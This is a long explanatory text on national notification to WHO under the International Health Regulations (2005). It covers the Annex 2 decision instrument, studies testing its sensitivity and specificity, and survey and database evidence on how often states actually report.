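Notification does not make an event public, as it did under the 1969 rules. WHO may use what the state sends to check facts, assess the risk and offer help. Unless the state agrees, WHO may not make the information generally available to other countries until one of these conditions applies:

- the Director-General has determined that the event is a PHEIC
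- WHO has confirmed that the infection or contamination has spread internationally
- control measures are unlikely to succeed, or the state cannot carry them out
- the movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international measures

WHO must consult the state before releasing the information. This gives the state some time to talk to WHO before its neighbours are told, but it cannot keep them from learning about a danger that is already moving towards them.

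If an event meets fewer than two criteria, the chart ends at a box that reads "Not notified at this stage", with an instruction to reassess when more information becomes available. The chart gives no date for reassessment, so whether it happens depends largely on whether somebody in the ministry is still following the event.

A state can consult WHO under Article 8 about events that do not require notification, especially those for which officials have too little information to complete the instrument. The state keeps WHO advised, discusses suitable health measures, and may ask for help in assessing the evidence. The confidentiality rules are the same as for a notification. The amendments changed the wording on consultation from "may" to "should", which is stronger but still weaker than the "shall" in Article 6.

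A ministry that is unsure whether it must notify an event can consult WHO instead of notifying or staying silent. A government could also use consultation to avoid notifying an event that already meets two criteria. Article 8 does not permit this, since it applies only to events that do not require notification.

### A contaminated syrup

In January 2023, WHO (2023) reported cough syrups with confirmed or suspected contamination in at least seven countries and more than 300 associated deaths in three of them, mostly of children under five. The contaminants were industrial solvents also used as antifreeze (WHO, *Contaminated medicines affecting children*). The following case is invented and involves a different contaminant.

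On Monday morning a doctor at a district hospital reports nine children with mouth burns and failing kidneys. All nine took the same cough syrup, and the bottles smell of disinfectant. The district health officer finds that nine cases is far more than normal, judges the event urgent, and tells the national ministry at 4 p.m. The ministry has 48 hours, until 4 p.m. on Wednesday, to assess it.

By Tuesday evening a laboratory has identified the disinfectant, and inspectors have traced it to a mislabelled drum at a small factory. The country has had several such accidents before, none of which led to restrictions abroad. Factory records show that the batch contained 1,200 bottles, and 400 of them went to a neighbouring country.

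Officials now apply the four criteria:

1. **Serious?** Yes. There are many cases for one district, and the patients are children.
2. **Unusual or unexpected?** No. Officials know the poison and its source, the injuries are what doctors would expect, and similar accidents have happened before.
3. **Risk of international spread?** Yes. The syrup is the vehicle for the poison, and 400 bottles have already crossed a border.
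4. **Risk of restrictions?** Yes. The source is a contaminated product that the factory exported.

The event meets three criteria. If officials finish the assessment at six on Tuesday evening, they must notify WHO by six on Wednesday evening and report the measures they have taken, such as a recall. WHO can probably pass the warning to the neighbouring country straight away, because that country needs to act on the exported bottles immediately.

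Suppose instead that the factory sold all 1,200 bottles within the district. The event is still serious because the children are just as ill, but no bottle has crossed a border, the area has few foreign visitors, and nobody abroad has asked about the case. The event meets only the first criterion, so the state does not have to notify WHO. It should still keep WHO advised under Article 8, and must reassess if, for instance, a bottle turns up in another country.

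Exporting the bottles changed two answers at once, which shows that one fact can satisfy the two-of-four rule. A contaminated export will nearly always meet the third and fourth criteria together, even if nobody is seriously ill.

The answer to the second question is the least certain. Another official might find it unusual for a medicine to poison nine children in one district, no matter how often such accidents happen elsewhere in the country. If the laboratory had not identified the poison by Tuesday evening, the cause would have been unknown, so even the purely local event would have been both serious and unusual, and the state would have had to notify WHO.

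### Why other countries' reactions count

The local syrup case also becomes notifiable if foreign newspaper reporters call the ministry about it. The answer to question 11 is then yes, so the event meets the first and fourth criteria, even though the danger to children has not increased.

The fourth criterion is odd because the risk of a restriction counts even if the restriction would be unjustified. Haustein and colleagues note that political considerations may heavily influence that risk. The final wording also made it easier to answer yes. In the early draft, the question on foreign media was about a "high degree" of attention, whereas requests for information are now enough. The draft's question about past restrictions referred to restrictions "against the affected country", which officials could have taken to mean their own country. Without that phrase, question 8 covers restrictions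 on anyone. On a literal reading, the answer is yes for almost any cholera outbreak because of the restrictions on Peru in 1991, so even the quiet rural outbreak in the training exercise might be notifiable.

The criterion still makes sense, because a needless border closure defeats one of the Regulations' aims even if the outbreak is harmless. If WHO knows about the event early, it can give other governments reliable information before they act on rumours. A state that significantly interferes with international traffic must explain its measures to WHO within 48 hours of introducing them, according to WHO's *IHR Travel & Trade Measures*, and WHO may ask the state to reconsider. WHO can judge that explanation better if it has already heard from the affected country.

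The two-of-four rule also limits the fourth criterion's effect, because a risk of restrictions is never enough by itself to require notification. If states applied only the other three criteria and still needed two yeses, 8 of the 16 possible patterns of answers would require notification. The fourth criterion adds three more, those with a yes to the risk of restrictions and to exactly one other criterion.

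The greater difficulty is that the criterion works against the government's own interest. The more a ministry fears a trade ban, the more clearly it has to answer yes, and the more it stands to lose if notifying brings the ban about. A finance minister may therefore see the threat as a reason to wait, even though under the instrument it is a reason to report. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* summarises research which concluded that political considerations, based on the threat of such restrictions, were among the likely barriers to notification.

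Question 11 is also least useful when a government hides an outbreak. Foreign reporters cannot ask about an event they have not heard of, so a hidden outbreak is less likely to meet the fourth criterion than the same outbreak would be if it were widely reported. The other questions do not depend on publicity, and WHO can ask a state to verify unofficial reports.

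## Tests of the instrument on invented and past events

The World Health Assembly expected a first evaluation of the decision instrument in May 2009. By then WHO had a count from its own records and a plan for further studies, which experts from 13 states had helped draw up in October 2008, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2009). Two teams then tested how well the instrument separates events that matter from those that do not. A team in Geneva gave invented events to national officials, and a team based mainly in London applied the four criteria to past disease events.

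Both teams borrowed their measures from medicine, where doctors use them to judge screening tests:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly important events that the test marks as notifiable.
- **Specificity** is the share of unimportant events that the test correctly leaves out.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of events marked as notifiable that are truly important.

A ministry that notified every event would have 100% sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither figure means much without the other. The positive predictive value also depends on how common important events are.

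To calculate these figures, somebody has to decide which events are truly important. Both teams relied on panels of experts for this, because outbreaks have no equivalent of the biopsy used to check a cancer screening test.

### Ten invented events

WHO commissioned and paid for the Geneva survey, which Haustein and colleagues published in 2011. Two of the five authors worked in WHO's IHR department. Between November 2009 and January 2010 the team invited 193 focal points to assess ten short scenarios, and 142 (74%) did so. The countries that answered did not differ significantly in population or income from those that did not.

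For each scenario, officials first gave their personal opinion on whether the event was notifiable. They then judged whether it met each of the four criteria and whether the Regulations required notification. Most had little practice with Annex 2, as 18% had not used it in the previous year and another 51% had used it less than once a month.

Seven experts answered the same questions about the criteria and notification. The team treated an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it. By that standard five events were notifiable:

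- pneumonia resembling SARS that had killed health workers
- drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic
- the failure of HIV drugs
- a case of polio caused by wild poliovirus
- wheat containing ochratoxin A, a poison that moulds produce

Four events were not notifiable, including a moderate rise in dengue, the local appearance of a *Klebsiella* bacterium resistant to every antibiotic, and an accident that caused blast and burn injuries. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock and very rarely people.

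A median of 82% of officials agreed with the experts on the five notifiable events, compared with 51% on the other four. The typical official recognised four of the five notifiable events but correctly ruled out only two of the other four. The difference between sensitivity and specificity was statistically significant, but the figures are rough because one answer changes an official's specificity by 25 percentage points.

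On average, officials agreed with the experts on 6.19 of the nine events on which the experts had a clear view. An official who marked every event as notifiable would have scored 5. Scores were related to national income and to how often officials used Annex 2, but together these explained only 15% of the variation.

The polio scenario should have been the easiest, because polio is on the list of always-notifiable diseases. But agreement on the five notifiable events ranged from 76% to 91%, so at least 9% of respondents, or about 13 countries, did not mark the polio case as notifiable. The questionnaire may have confused some of them, since respondents had to go through the four criteria even for polio.

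### Which events divided the officials

Officials agreed on questions they could answer with common sense, but disagreed when the answer depended on where they set the cutoff. Few disputed that arsenic in drinking water was serious, or that a disease like SARS that was killing health workers was both serious and unusual.

For dengue, officials disagreed about whether a moderate increase in cases was serious. Haustein and colleagues conclude that officials would agree fully only if WHO set numerical thresholds.

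Most officials thought the resistant *Klebsiella* was serious, so the decision depended on whether it was also unusual or unexpected. For years doctors had expected antibiotic resistance to increase, but a strain that no antibiotic could treat was still rare in 2009. An official could reasonably answer either way, and the experts were also divided.

About 78% of officials would have notified the outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, although the disease hardly ever infects people. A large outbreak in livestock can lead to severe trade restrictions, and Annex 2 does not clearly explain how to handle an animal disease.

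Officials had little doubt that the explosion's blast and burn injuries posed no risk of international spread and would not lead to travel or trade restrictions. The experts would not have notified the accident, but at most 60% of officials agreed with them. The others presumably thought it was both serious and unusual, which is enough under the two-of-four rule even if an event cannot affect any other country. That rule makes sense for an unexplained pneumonia, because nobody can yet rule out international spread, but much less sense for an explosion with an obvious cause.

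International spread was the hardest criterion to judge. On ten of the 36 questions about individual criteria, fewer than 60% of officials gave the same answer, and five of these ten concerned the risk of spread. Officials disagreed about this risk even for the pneumonia resembling SARS, probably because the examples in Annex 2 mostly concern the circumstances of an event rather than the agent. This disagreement did not affect whether the event had to be notified, because the pneumonia already met the first two criteria.

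Officials also gave varied answers on the risk of travel or trade restrictions, particularly for the pneumonia, the HIV drugs and the contaminated wheat, where they had to guess how other governments would react.

### What happened when officials broke the rule

The experts followed the two-of-four rule every time. Among the officials, 64% broke it at least once, and 15% of all their assessments did not follow it.

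Excluding polio, officials found that at least two criteria were met in 71% of assessments, but they concluded that the Regulations required notification in only 66%. Some therefore decided against notifying events that qualified by their own answers. Others must have decided to notify events that did not qualify, because breaches in one direction only would have produced a gap of 15 points instead of five.

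In this survey, the officials' departures from the rule prevented some false alarms without significantly lowering sensitivity. If officials had followed the rule strictly, the typical official would have left out only one of the four unimportant events instead of two.

The experts followed the rule and still left out all four events, so the rule alone does not explain the false alarms. The officials answered the questions about the criteria differently. Only 14% of them agreed with the experts that one criterion was unmet. Some officials seem to have answered yes too readily and then corrected the result with their own judgment. Training them to obey the rule could therefore lead to more false alarms unless WHO also trained them to answer the questions more consistently.

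The instrument also seems to have changed officials' decisions only slightly. In their personal opinion, 62% of the events should be notified, compared with 66% when they applied the Regulations. Haustein and colleagues take this as a sign that using Annex 2 properly might make some events more likely to be notified. But the same people answered both questions, one after the other, so the survey cannot show what they would have decided without seeing the four criteria.

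### How much the survey can tell us

The experts were not entirely independent of the instrument. Six of the seven had attended WHO's 2008 consultation on Annex 2. One, Preben Aavitsland, had chaired the group that revised the instrument in February 2005. People who have discussed a text together probably interpret its vague words similarly, and an official in another country may read them differently. Even so, fewer than five of the seven experts agreed on the answer to nine of the 36 questions about the criteria.

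The officials also answered anonymously about invented outbreaks, so marking an event as notifiable could not harm their country's trade or tourism. Some may have felt that an unnecessary notification looked better than a missed one. The 82% figure therefore reflects what officials think a country should notify, and is probably higher than the share of events that governments would actually notify.

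The scenarios were simpler than real events in other ways. Each gave the facts in a few lines, but a ministry learns about an outbreak piece by piece and may have to assess it several times. The person who responds on behalf of the focal point may also have little say in a real decision, which can involve other ministries and politicians.

Haustein and colleagues argue that low notification in practice is more likely to come from such barriers within countries than from a fault in Annex 2. The survey partly supports this. Officials can recognise most clear cases when given the facts, so the wording does not prevent them from notifying. But the survey did not measure surveillance, the flow of information or political pressure, so it cannot show which of these barriers matters most.

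### A test on 175 past events

The invented scenarios were too few for a good estimate of sensitivity or specificity. An earlier WHO workshop, in 2006, also had too few events, reporting a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55% from only ten. Its methods and results were never published in full.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, used a much larger set of events. They started from a list of 335 times an infectious disease emerged worldwide between 1940 and 2004 and, working backwards from the most recent, identified 204 events. They removed 13 that were duplicates or did not fit the definition, and 16 with too little information. Of the 175 that remained, 70 involved a new pathogen, 54 drug resistance, 44 a rise in cases and 7 a new form of illness.

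One investigator took the part of a health ministry and applied the two-of-four rule to each event, using only information from the time.

Three experts, who did not know the investigator's decisions, then judged the same events with hindsight. Each expert scored four statements about each event, from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. The statements were that the event had been serious, that it had been unusual or unexpected, that it had spread internationally, and that it had led to travel or trade restrictions. The team added the three experts' scores for each statement. A total of +1, for example from two scores of +1 and one of −1, counted as agreement. An event was classed as truly of international concern if the panel agreed with at least two of the four statements.

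| | Truly of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Notifiable under the instrument | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Not notifiable | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The three measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is 44 out of 46, which the paper gives as 95.6%.
- Specificity is 49 out of 129, or 38%.
- Positive predictive value is 44 out of 124, or 35.5%. (The body of the paper gives 35.8%, but its abstract has the correct figure.)

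The instrument was much better at ruling out unimportant events than at identifying important ones. Of the 51 events it classed as not notifiable, 49 were not internationally important. But only 35.5% of the events it classed as notifiable were important, compared with 26% of the whole sample.

The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 46 truly important events. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 89.8% to 100%, but an exact calculation, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 85% to 99.5%. The paper does not name the two missed events, but it attributes the misses to human error and the difficulty of predicting how an event will develop.

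The investigator and the experts reached the same overall conclusion on only 53% of events. A ministry that never notified anything would have agreed with the experts on 74% but missed all 46 important events. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of a test meant to catch rare dangers.

### Why so many alarms counted as false

The investigator's answers matched the experts' judgment on seriousness for 49.7% of events and on unusualness for 58.3%. Agreement was higher on international spread, at 81.1%, and on travel or trade restrictions, at 96%. Edelstein and colleagues therefore suggest that efforts to reduce false alarms start by tightening the seriousness and unusualness criteria.

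That is reasonable, but the 96% does not prove that officials can predict restrictions well. Focal points in the Geneva survey had found such predictions difficult. If few of the past events led to restrictions, the investigator could have been right nearly every time by answering no. The paper does not report how many yes and no answers each percentage is based on.

The choice of events probably also lowered the specificity. The list covered diseases that were new, returning, drug-resistant or becoming more common. Nearly all such events are unusual in some way, so many would already have had one of the two yes answers needed for notification. A ministry also hears about ordinary outbreaks of familiar diseases, which should be easier to exclude.

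A more basic problem is how the study defined a false alarm. The investigator had to assess whether there was a significant risk of spread, while the experts considered whether the disease had in fact spread. If a new virus had a one-in-three chance of crossing a border and doctors contained it, the study could count the notification as a mistake, even though the state was right to notify. Some of the 80 false alarms were probably sensible warnings.

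The experts' standard was also based on the instrument's four criteria and its threshold of two. The study can therefore show whether early answers predicted later ones, but not whether the four criteria are the right ones. If an event was dangerous for a reason that none of them covers, both the investigator and the experts could have missed it, and the sensitivity of 95.6% would not reflect that.

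Several other features of the study make its figures less certain:

- A single investigator applied the criteria, so the study does not show how much the results would vary between officials.
- The investigator could recognise famous events, such as the emergence of Nipah virus, and may have been readier to mark them as notifiable. This would raise the sensitivity. The authors reply that such events would have been reported anyway because they had caused international concern.
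- The three experts, judged individually, matched the panel's overall verdict on 76.5%, 84.6% and 85.7% of events. They broadly agreed, but a different panel would probably have moved some events from one column of the table to the other.
- Johan Giesecke, one of the paper's authors, had belonged to the expert group that revised Annex 2 in 2005. The paper describes the three experts as independent of the investigator, but the research team had a link to the instrument's design.

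Of the 175 events, 126 came from WHO's regions for the Americas and Europe, which are rich and have good surveillance, and only eight came from its African region. The study found no strong evidence that accuracy varied by region, but eight African events are too few to rule out a large difference there.

The study also found no clear differences between types of event. The investigator and the experts agreed on 44% of events involving new pathogens, 61% of those involving a rise in cases and 59% of those involving drug resistance, but these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the instrument is less accurate for new pathogens, which the old disease list could not cover. Most of the errors on new pathogens must have been false alarms, since the investigator missed only two important events in the whole study.

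All 175 events were infectious. The Geneva survey included arsenic, contaminated wheat and an explosion, but a few short scenarios are weak evidence of how the instrument would perform on chemical or radiological events in general.

### How rarity multiplies false alarms

About a quarter of the events in the London study were truly important. A health ministry that investigates every unusual cluster of illness would probably find that a much smaller share are important. WHO recorded 684 events between June 2007 and the end of 2008, and none became a PHEIC. The first PHEIC came in April 2009, with the H1N1 influenza pandemic. An event can be important without becoming a PHEIC, but the record suggests the most dangerous events are rare.

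Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 events are important. With a sensitivity of 95.6%, the instrument would mark about 10 of them as notifiable. With a specificity of 38%, it would also wrongly mark 62% of the other 990, or 614. WHO would receive about 624 notifications, and only about one in 65 would concern an important event.

| Important events per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
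|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 263, as in the London study | 252 | 457 | 35.5% |
| 100 | 96 | 558 | 14.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 614 | 1.5% |

The test is equally sensitive and specific in every row. Only the share of important events changes.

Clearer wording alone would not solve this problem. If only 10 events in 1,000 matter, raising the specificity to 55%, the figure from the 2006 workshop, would still leave about 446 false alarms. The instrument would need a specificity of about 98% to bring the positive predictive value back to 35.5%.

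Filtering events before the national assessment could make a bigger difference. Edelstein and colleagues point out that officials would normally discard the least worrying events before applying the four criteria. If district and national staff discarded 900 of the 990 unimportant events and kept all 10 important ones, the instrument would produce about 56 false alarms instead of 614, and about one notification in seven would concern an important event.

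That example is optimistic. The events left after filtering would be harder to tell apart, so specificity might fall. Staff might also discard an important event before anyone applied the instrument. The London study did not measure that risk, because its investigator assessed every event in the sample. A country's overall sensitivity could therefore be well below 95.6% even if its focal point used Annex 2 perfectly.

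### When false alarms become a problem

Both research teams considered the false alarms acceptable. Haustein and colleagues wrote that low specificity was "not a major concern as long as the volume of notifications is low". Edelstein and colleagues argued that missing an important event would have far worse consequences than checking some unnecessary reports. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an independent committee, also described moderate specificity as consistent with the instrument's purpose.

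The argument that a late notification does more harm than a false alarm is persuasive. A few days' delay in learning about a virus like SARS could lead to many deaths, while WHO can check a false alarm in confidence and take no further action. A false alarm can still harm the state that reported it if the news leaks and other countries restrict trade.

The argument about low volume is weaker. Volume was low partly because states seldom used the formal procedure. Among the 684 events, WHO could identify only 14 reports as notifications. If every state applied the instrument to every event it covers, the number of false alarms could rise sharply. Edelstein and colleagues recognised this and said that WHO might then need to make the instrument more specific. Without that change, WHO might need more staff to handle the false alarms.

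The researchers proposed clearer definitions, more specific criteria and better training. By 2011 WHO had expanded its guidance to include 16 worked scenarios, as an expert consultation had recommended before either study appeared. It is unclear whether this made officials more consistent. WHO's page about Annex 2 lists only the evaluations of 2009 and 2010, and the later *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* asked officials about their own use of the instrument but did not test their accuracy. The older results still matter because the 2024 amendments left the four criteria almost unchanged.

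Tighter criteria could lead officials to miss dangerous events. If an event needed at least 50 cases to count as serious, officials would notify fewer minor outbreaks, but they might also dismiss the first three cases of a new and deadly virus. Haustein and colleagues suggested more specific criteria for common events, which would largely avoid this problem. Doctors know how many dengue cases to expect in a normal season, so WHO could set a threshold for dengue and keep the open-ended questions for new diseases.

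## What national officials say, and what states have reported

The two tests cover what people decide when given the facts of an event. To find out what happens in practice, researchers have asked focal points about their work, and WHO has reviewed its own records. The focal points say the instrument is useful and that they apply it regularly, but the records contain very few notifications.

### What focal points think of the instrument

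In late 2009, while the Geneva team was collecting answers about its ten invented events, a University of Ottawa team was asking the same national focal points about their experience. WHO also commissioned this study. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports 29 telephone interviews, with extra weight on low- and middle-income countries. The team then invited all 193 focal points to complete an online survey, and 133 did.

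About 95% of the national officials surveyed found Annex 2 always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify, and 88% rated their own knowledge of it as excellent or good. Asked how often they used it to assess events, 47% said "always" and 30% "usually".

The 77% figure does not mean that offices use Annex 2 often. In the Geneva survey, 69% of focal points had used it less than once a month, or not at all, in the previous year. An office that assesses two events a year and uses Annex 2 for both "always" uses it. In the Ottawa interviews, some offices applied the instrument to every event in their national surveillance system. Others used it only for events they already suspected were notifiable, so they had made much of the decision before they opened it.

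The first Review Committee, the independent panel whose report WHO published in 2011, adds that 59% of the focal points in the Ottawa survey thought Annex 2 was "never sufficiently sensitive". This answer seems to contradict the others, as well as both tests, in which the instrument's weakness was false alarms rather than missed events. The officials may have been thinking of the range of hazards it covers, since in the same survey they complained that Annex 2 was too centred on human disease and dealt poorly with animal diseases, chemical spills, and contaminated food or water. While 88% called it fully relevant to smallpox, only 45% said so of chemical contamination and 27% of infections in animals.

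### What information reaches the focal point

A focal point can assess only the events it hears about. The Ottawa team asked which kinds of data each office could obtain:

| Type of event | Focal points with access to data |
|---|---:|
| Human influenza from a new subtype | 95% |
| Polio from wild poliovirus | 74% |
| Contaminated food | 70% |
| Infectious diseases in animals | 61% |
| Contaminated water | 57% |
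| Contaminated or faulty medicines | 48% |
| Chemical contamination of products or the environment | 39% |
| Bioterrorist attack | 34% |
| Radiological or nuclear spill | 29% |

Some officials may have answered "no" because their country had no such events. Only 45% reported access to data on smallpox, for example, which no longer exists in nature. But the reported sources of data fit the same pattern. Nearly all focal points received surveillance data from health agencies, 58% from agriculture, 34% from environment and 6% from energy agencies. The first people to learn that a radiation source is missing may work for a regulator that has never sent the focal point anything.

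The focal points also doubted that other officials knew the instrument. Only 30% rated awareness of Annex 2 in their national government as excellent or good, and only 10% gave local government those ratings. Local staff don't need to apply the four criteria themselves, but somebody there has to realise that an event is worth passing on.

This problem persisted ten years later. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer and colleagues, 2021) covers 121 of the 196 focal points, surveyed in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19. Only 55% thought that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to contact them.

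### Sign-off and fear

In the Ottawa survey, 40% of focal points needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. In the interviews, officials called the 24-hour deadline reasonable but said that needing senior officials' approval made delays inevitable. In the 2019 survey, more than 35% of respondents said that other ministries or agencies had to clear their notifications. The two surveys asked different questions, so these figures do not show whether the problem had eased.

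The Ottawa team also asked what worried officials about contacting WHO, or their counterparts in neighbouring countries, at an early stage:

| Possible effect of early contact | Worried when contacting WHO | Worried when contacting neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unnecessary media attention | 28% | 25% |
| Unnecessary alarm in their own government | 25% | 15% |
| Unnecessary alarm in WHO | 23% | 11% |
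| Unnecessary travel or trade restrictions | 18% | 22% |
| Unnecessary alarm in a neighbouring government | 16% | 31% |
| None of the listed worries | 42% | 45% |

The 18% who mentioned restrictions seems low, given what happened to India in 1994. But the respondents were health officials, and a minister of trade or tourism might have answered differently. WHO had also commissioned the survey, which asked officials about a duty they owe to WHO. Anema and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given the answers they thought WHO wanted.

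By 2019 the list of possible obstacles was longer, and more officials chose from it. Packer and colleagues asked how much each of 11 factors affected timely notification. Officials most often cited concern about how WHO would use the information and uncertainty about how to report an event (53% each), followed by the confidentiality of reports (45%), lack of authority to notify (41%), political challenges (41%) and damage to the country's image (40%). Fewer cited harm to tourism or trade (33%) or weak surveillance (31%).

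Concern about WHO's use of the information probably partly reflects fear of restrictions. The questionnaire's example of such use was "dissemination to other countries", and other countries can restrict trade only once they know about an event. If the two concerns do overlap, the 33% understates how much the expected reaction abroad influences the decision.

Only 5% of officials said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential PHEIC, and most of the reasons they gave were harmless, such as a local outbreak with no risk of spreading abroad. But one wrote "maybe fear of its impact". Another 13% of focal points had never notified WHO of anything. Most of the rest said they had relied mostly or completely on Annex 2 when they notified.

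National focal points were more candid about notifying late. After deciding that an event was notifiable, 28% said they usually took 48 to 72 hours to notify WHO, and another 69% said they took 24 to 48 hours.

### From 684 events to 14 notifications

WHO logs events in an internal database, the Event Management System. Staff enter an event when a state notifies it, when WHO asks a state to verify an unofficial report, or when a state asks for help. Under the procedure in WHO's *2014 Joint Report AFRO AMRO EURO* (2020), staff should also enter any event that meets at least two of the four criteria, whether or not the state has applied them.

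The number of recorded events is still a poor guide to how many notifications states were required to make. An alarming news story can turn out to describe an ordinary flu season. WHO (2022) counted 7,321 events from 2001 to the end of 2020 and had substantiated 68% of them, meaning it had confirmed a hazard or found more cases than normal. Even a substantiated event may meet only one of the four criteria.

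For the first 18 months of the new rules, WHO traced where its information had come from. The Review Committee summarises this database study, and WHO's 2009 report to the Assembly adds the number of formal notifications:

| June 2007 to the end of 2008 | Number | Share of recorded events |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events WHO recorded | 684 | 100% |
| Events that a focal point reported first | 107 | 16% |
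| First reports with evidence that the state had used Annex 2 | 23 | 3% |
| Reports that WHO could identify as notifications | 14 | 2% |

The 14 come from a separate count, so they may not all be among the 23. More than 190 states made 14 identifiable notifications in a year and a half.

Officials may have used Annex 2 even when their reports show no sign of it, because a focal point can work through the four criteria and then send WHO a short e-mail that mentions none of them. The low number of events that states reported first is harder to explain away, although it is partly because the press reports quickly. A state can also notify WHO properly after the media have reported an outbreak, as Mexico did in 2009 when WHO's regional office asked about one it had seen in the local media.

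Judged by WHO's response, the events that focal points raised themselves were about as serious as those WHO had to ask about. WHO gave assistance in 26% of the events in each group and posted information for all states on about 6% of each. If governments had been reporting trivial events and hiding serious ones, WHO would probably have had to act more often on the events it found itself. These are crude measures, though, since a government that wants to play down an outbreak is unlikely to ask for help with it.

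The share of events first reported by focal points grew to 33% in 2009. Open sources, mainly the news media, supplied 35%, and WHO or other UN agencies 22%. The committee thought the pandemic had stimulated reporting and hoped the increase would last.

The committee still concluded that focal points were "not yet a timely source" of early information. It found that many countries had intricate clearance procedures and that "notification appears to have a high threshold in some countries", which may mean political interference in an assessment that epidemiologists should make. The finding does not include the countries' names or number, and the words "appears" and "may" make it closer to an informed suspicion than a measurement. However, the committee had interviewed focal points, health authorities and WHO staff, and interviews may reveal things that are not recorded in a database.

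### Notifications in the Western Pacific

Fearnley and Li (2013), both of WHO's regional office, reviewed the e-mails in the office's dedicated IHR inbox from January 2010 to June 2013 for *Public health event communications in the Western Pacific Region*. The inbox received between 1,100 and 2,000 e-mails a year. In those three and a half years, states notified about 50 events, ten of which needed no further action.

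The notifications came from 14 countries and areas, including Hong Kong and New Caledonia, in a region with 27 focal points. Australia and China notified most often. Fearnley and Li suggest that those that sent no notifications either had no event that met the criteria or lacked the surveillance to detect one. They do not mention the possibility that a government knew of an event and did not report it. Emails in an inbox cannot show which explanation is right, and they exclude telephone calls and other channels.

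Influenza accounted for many of the notifications. Four countries and areas sent 24 notifications about H5N1 bird flu, and China's 2013 H7N9 outbreak alone led to more than 30. Both viruses were classed as new influenza subtypes, which are always notifiable. Because one outbreak can produce dozens of notifications, the total can rise even if states are not reporting more events.

The office also runs an annual exercise. In December 2012, 21 of the 27 focal points took part, responding to an invented event with nothing at stake for their countries, as in the Geneva survey. More than 86% used Annex 2 to conclude that the event was notifiable, and 15 completed the notification within the five hours allowed.

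### Who raised events first from 2017 to 2020

WHO's African, American and European offices publish joint reports on the events they record. WHO (2018) covers 2017, WHO (2020) covers 2018, and the 2022 report covers 2020. The reports do not separate formal notifications from other messages. They count warnings that European governments post on the European Commission's alert system as coming from the state, along with health ministry messages that bypass the focal point. The percentages below are therefore an upper limit on the share of events that states notified before WHO heard of them from anyone else.

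| | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **First raised by the state** | | | |
| Americas | 53% | 66% | 74% |
| Europe | 57% | 74% | 82% |
| Africa | 9% | 2% | 19% |
| **Replied to WHO's questions within 24 hours** | | | |
| Americas | 38% | 39% | 62% |
| Europe | 75% | 67% | 88% |

The first three rows cover all recorded events in 2017 but only substantiated ones in 2018 and 2020, so part of the rise after 2017 may come from that difference.

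The African figures are weak evidence of how much African governments report. Focal points there usually report to WHO's country office, which passes the information to the regional office, and the database then lists WHO as the source. The share attributed to states fell sharply in 2015, and WHO thinks the likely reason is a change in recording practice. The region has no reply times because it does not systematically record its requests for verification.

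In the Americas, the share of events that states reported before WHO found them grew from 2007 to 2014 and then fell for several years. WHO said the fall might be because its own monitoring of news and other sources had become faster, but it had not investigated this. Faster monitoring can lower the share even if health ministries report as promptly as before, because WHO finds more events before they do.

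The high figures for 2020 are a special case. COVID-19 accounted for 55% of substantiated events worldwide, because some regions logged its arrival in each country as a new event. By then every government was looking for the disease and knew that others had it, and reporting a first case of a known pandemic is a much easier decision than reporting an unexplained cluster that nobody else has seen. WHO links the faster replies that year to the urgency of the pandemic.

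From 2007 to 2020, states were the first source for an average of 43% of substantiated events a year, and WHO first learned of the rest from other sources. That is a marked improvement on the early months, when focal points raised 16% of events, but the earlier figure is a share of all recorded events, not only substantiated ones.

### How many events were not infectious

Of the 5,013 events that WHO substantiated between 2001 and 2020, 80% were infectious:

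| Type of hazard | Substantiated events, 2001–2020 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Infectious disease | 4,018 | 80% |
| Animal disease that can affect people | 266 | 5% |
| Disaster | 238 | 5% |
| Food safety | 236 | 5% |
| Contaminated or faulty medical product | 76 | 2% |
| Chemical | 73 | 1% |
| Other, including radiological and unknown causes | 106 | 2% |

About 20% of the events were therefore not classed as infectious, or 15% without the animal diseases. WHO counted fewer than four chemical events a year worldwide. These figures cover events from every source, not only those that states notified, and the records begin six years before the new rules. Among the events that states notified in the Western Pacific, Fearnley and Li mention only two that were clearly not infectious: a food safety problem with seaweed products in Australia and the nuclear accident that followed the 2011 earthquake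 in Japan.

Infectious diseases may simply cause most of the events that threaten other countries, but the regional differences suggest that detection matters too. Food safety made up 13% of substantiated events in Europe (90 events) but 1% in Africa (25 events). Europe's food is unlikely to be more dangerous. WHO attributes the European figure partly to established partnerships, including the EU's rapid alert system for food. Events involving a hazard reach WHO's records where a separate network already looks for that hazard and routinely shares what it finds.

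### Why the surveys and the records differ

Anema and colleagues noted that their results were "in direct contrast" with WHO's database study. The contrast arises partly because the two studies are not directly comparable. The survey began nine months after the period covered by the database study ended, and the first PHEIC was declared in between. An official who always uses Annex 2 may also correctly find that most events do not qualify for notification. But these points can hardly explain why there were only 14 notifications worldwide.

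Weak surveillance partly explains why states do not report some events, especially chemical and radiological ones. It is a poor explanation for the events in WHO's database, because somebody had noticed those. Slow communication inside the country is a better explanation for them, since a local reporter can publish a story while the district hospital's report is still on its way to the capital. Weak surveillance could still do a lot of damage without widening the gap between the surveys and the records, because an outbreak that nobody detects appears in neither.

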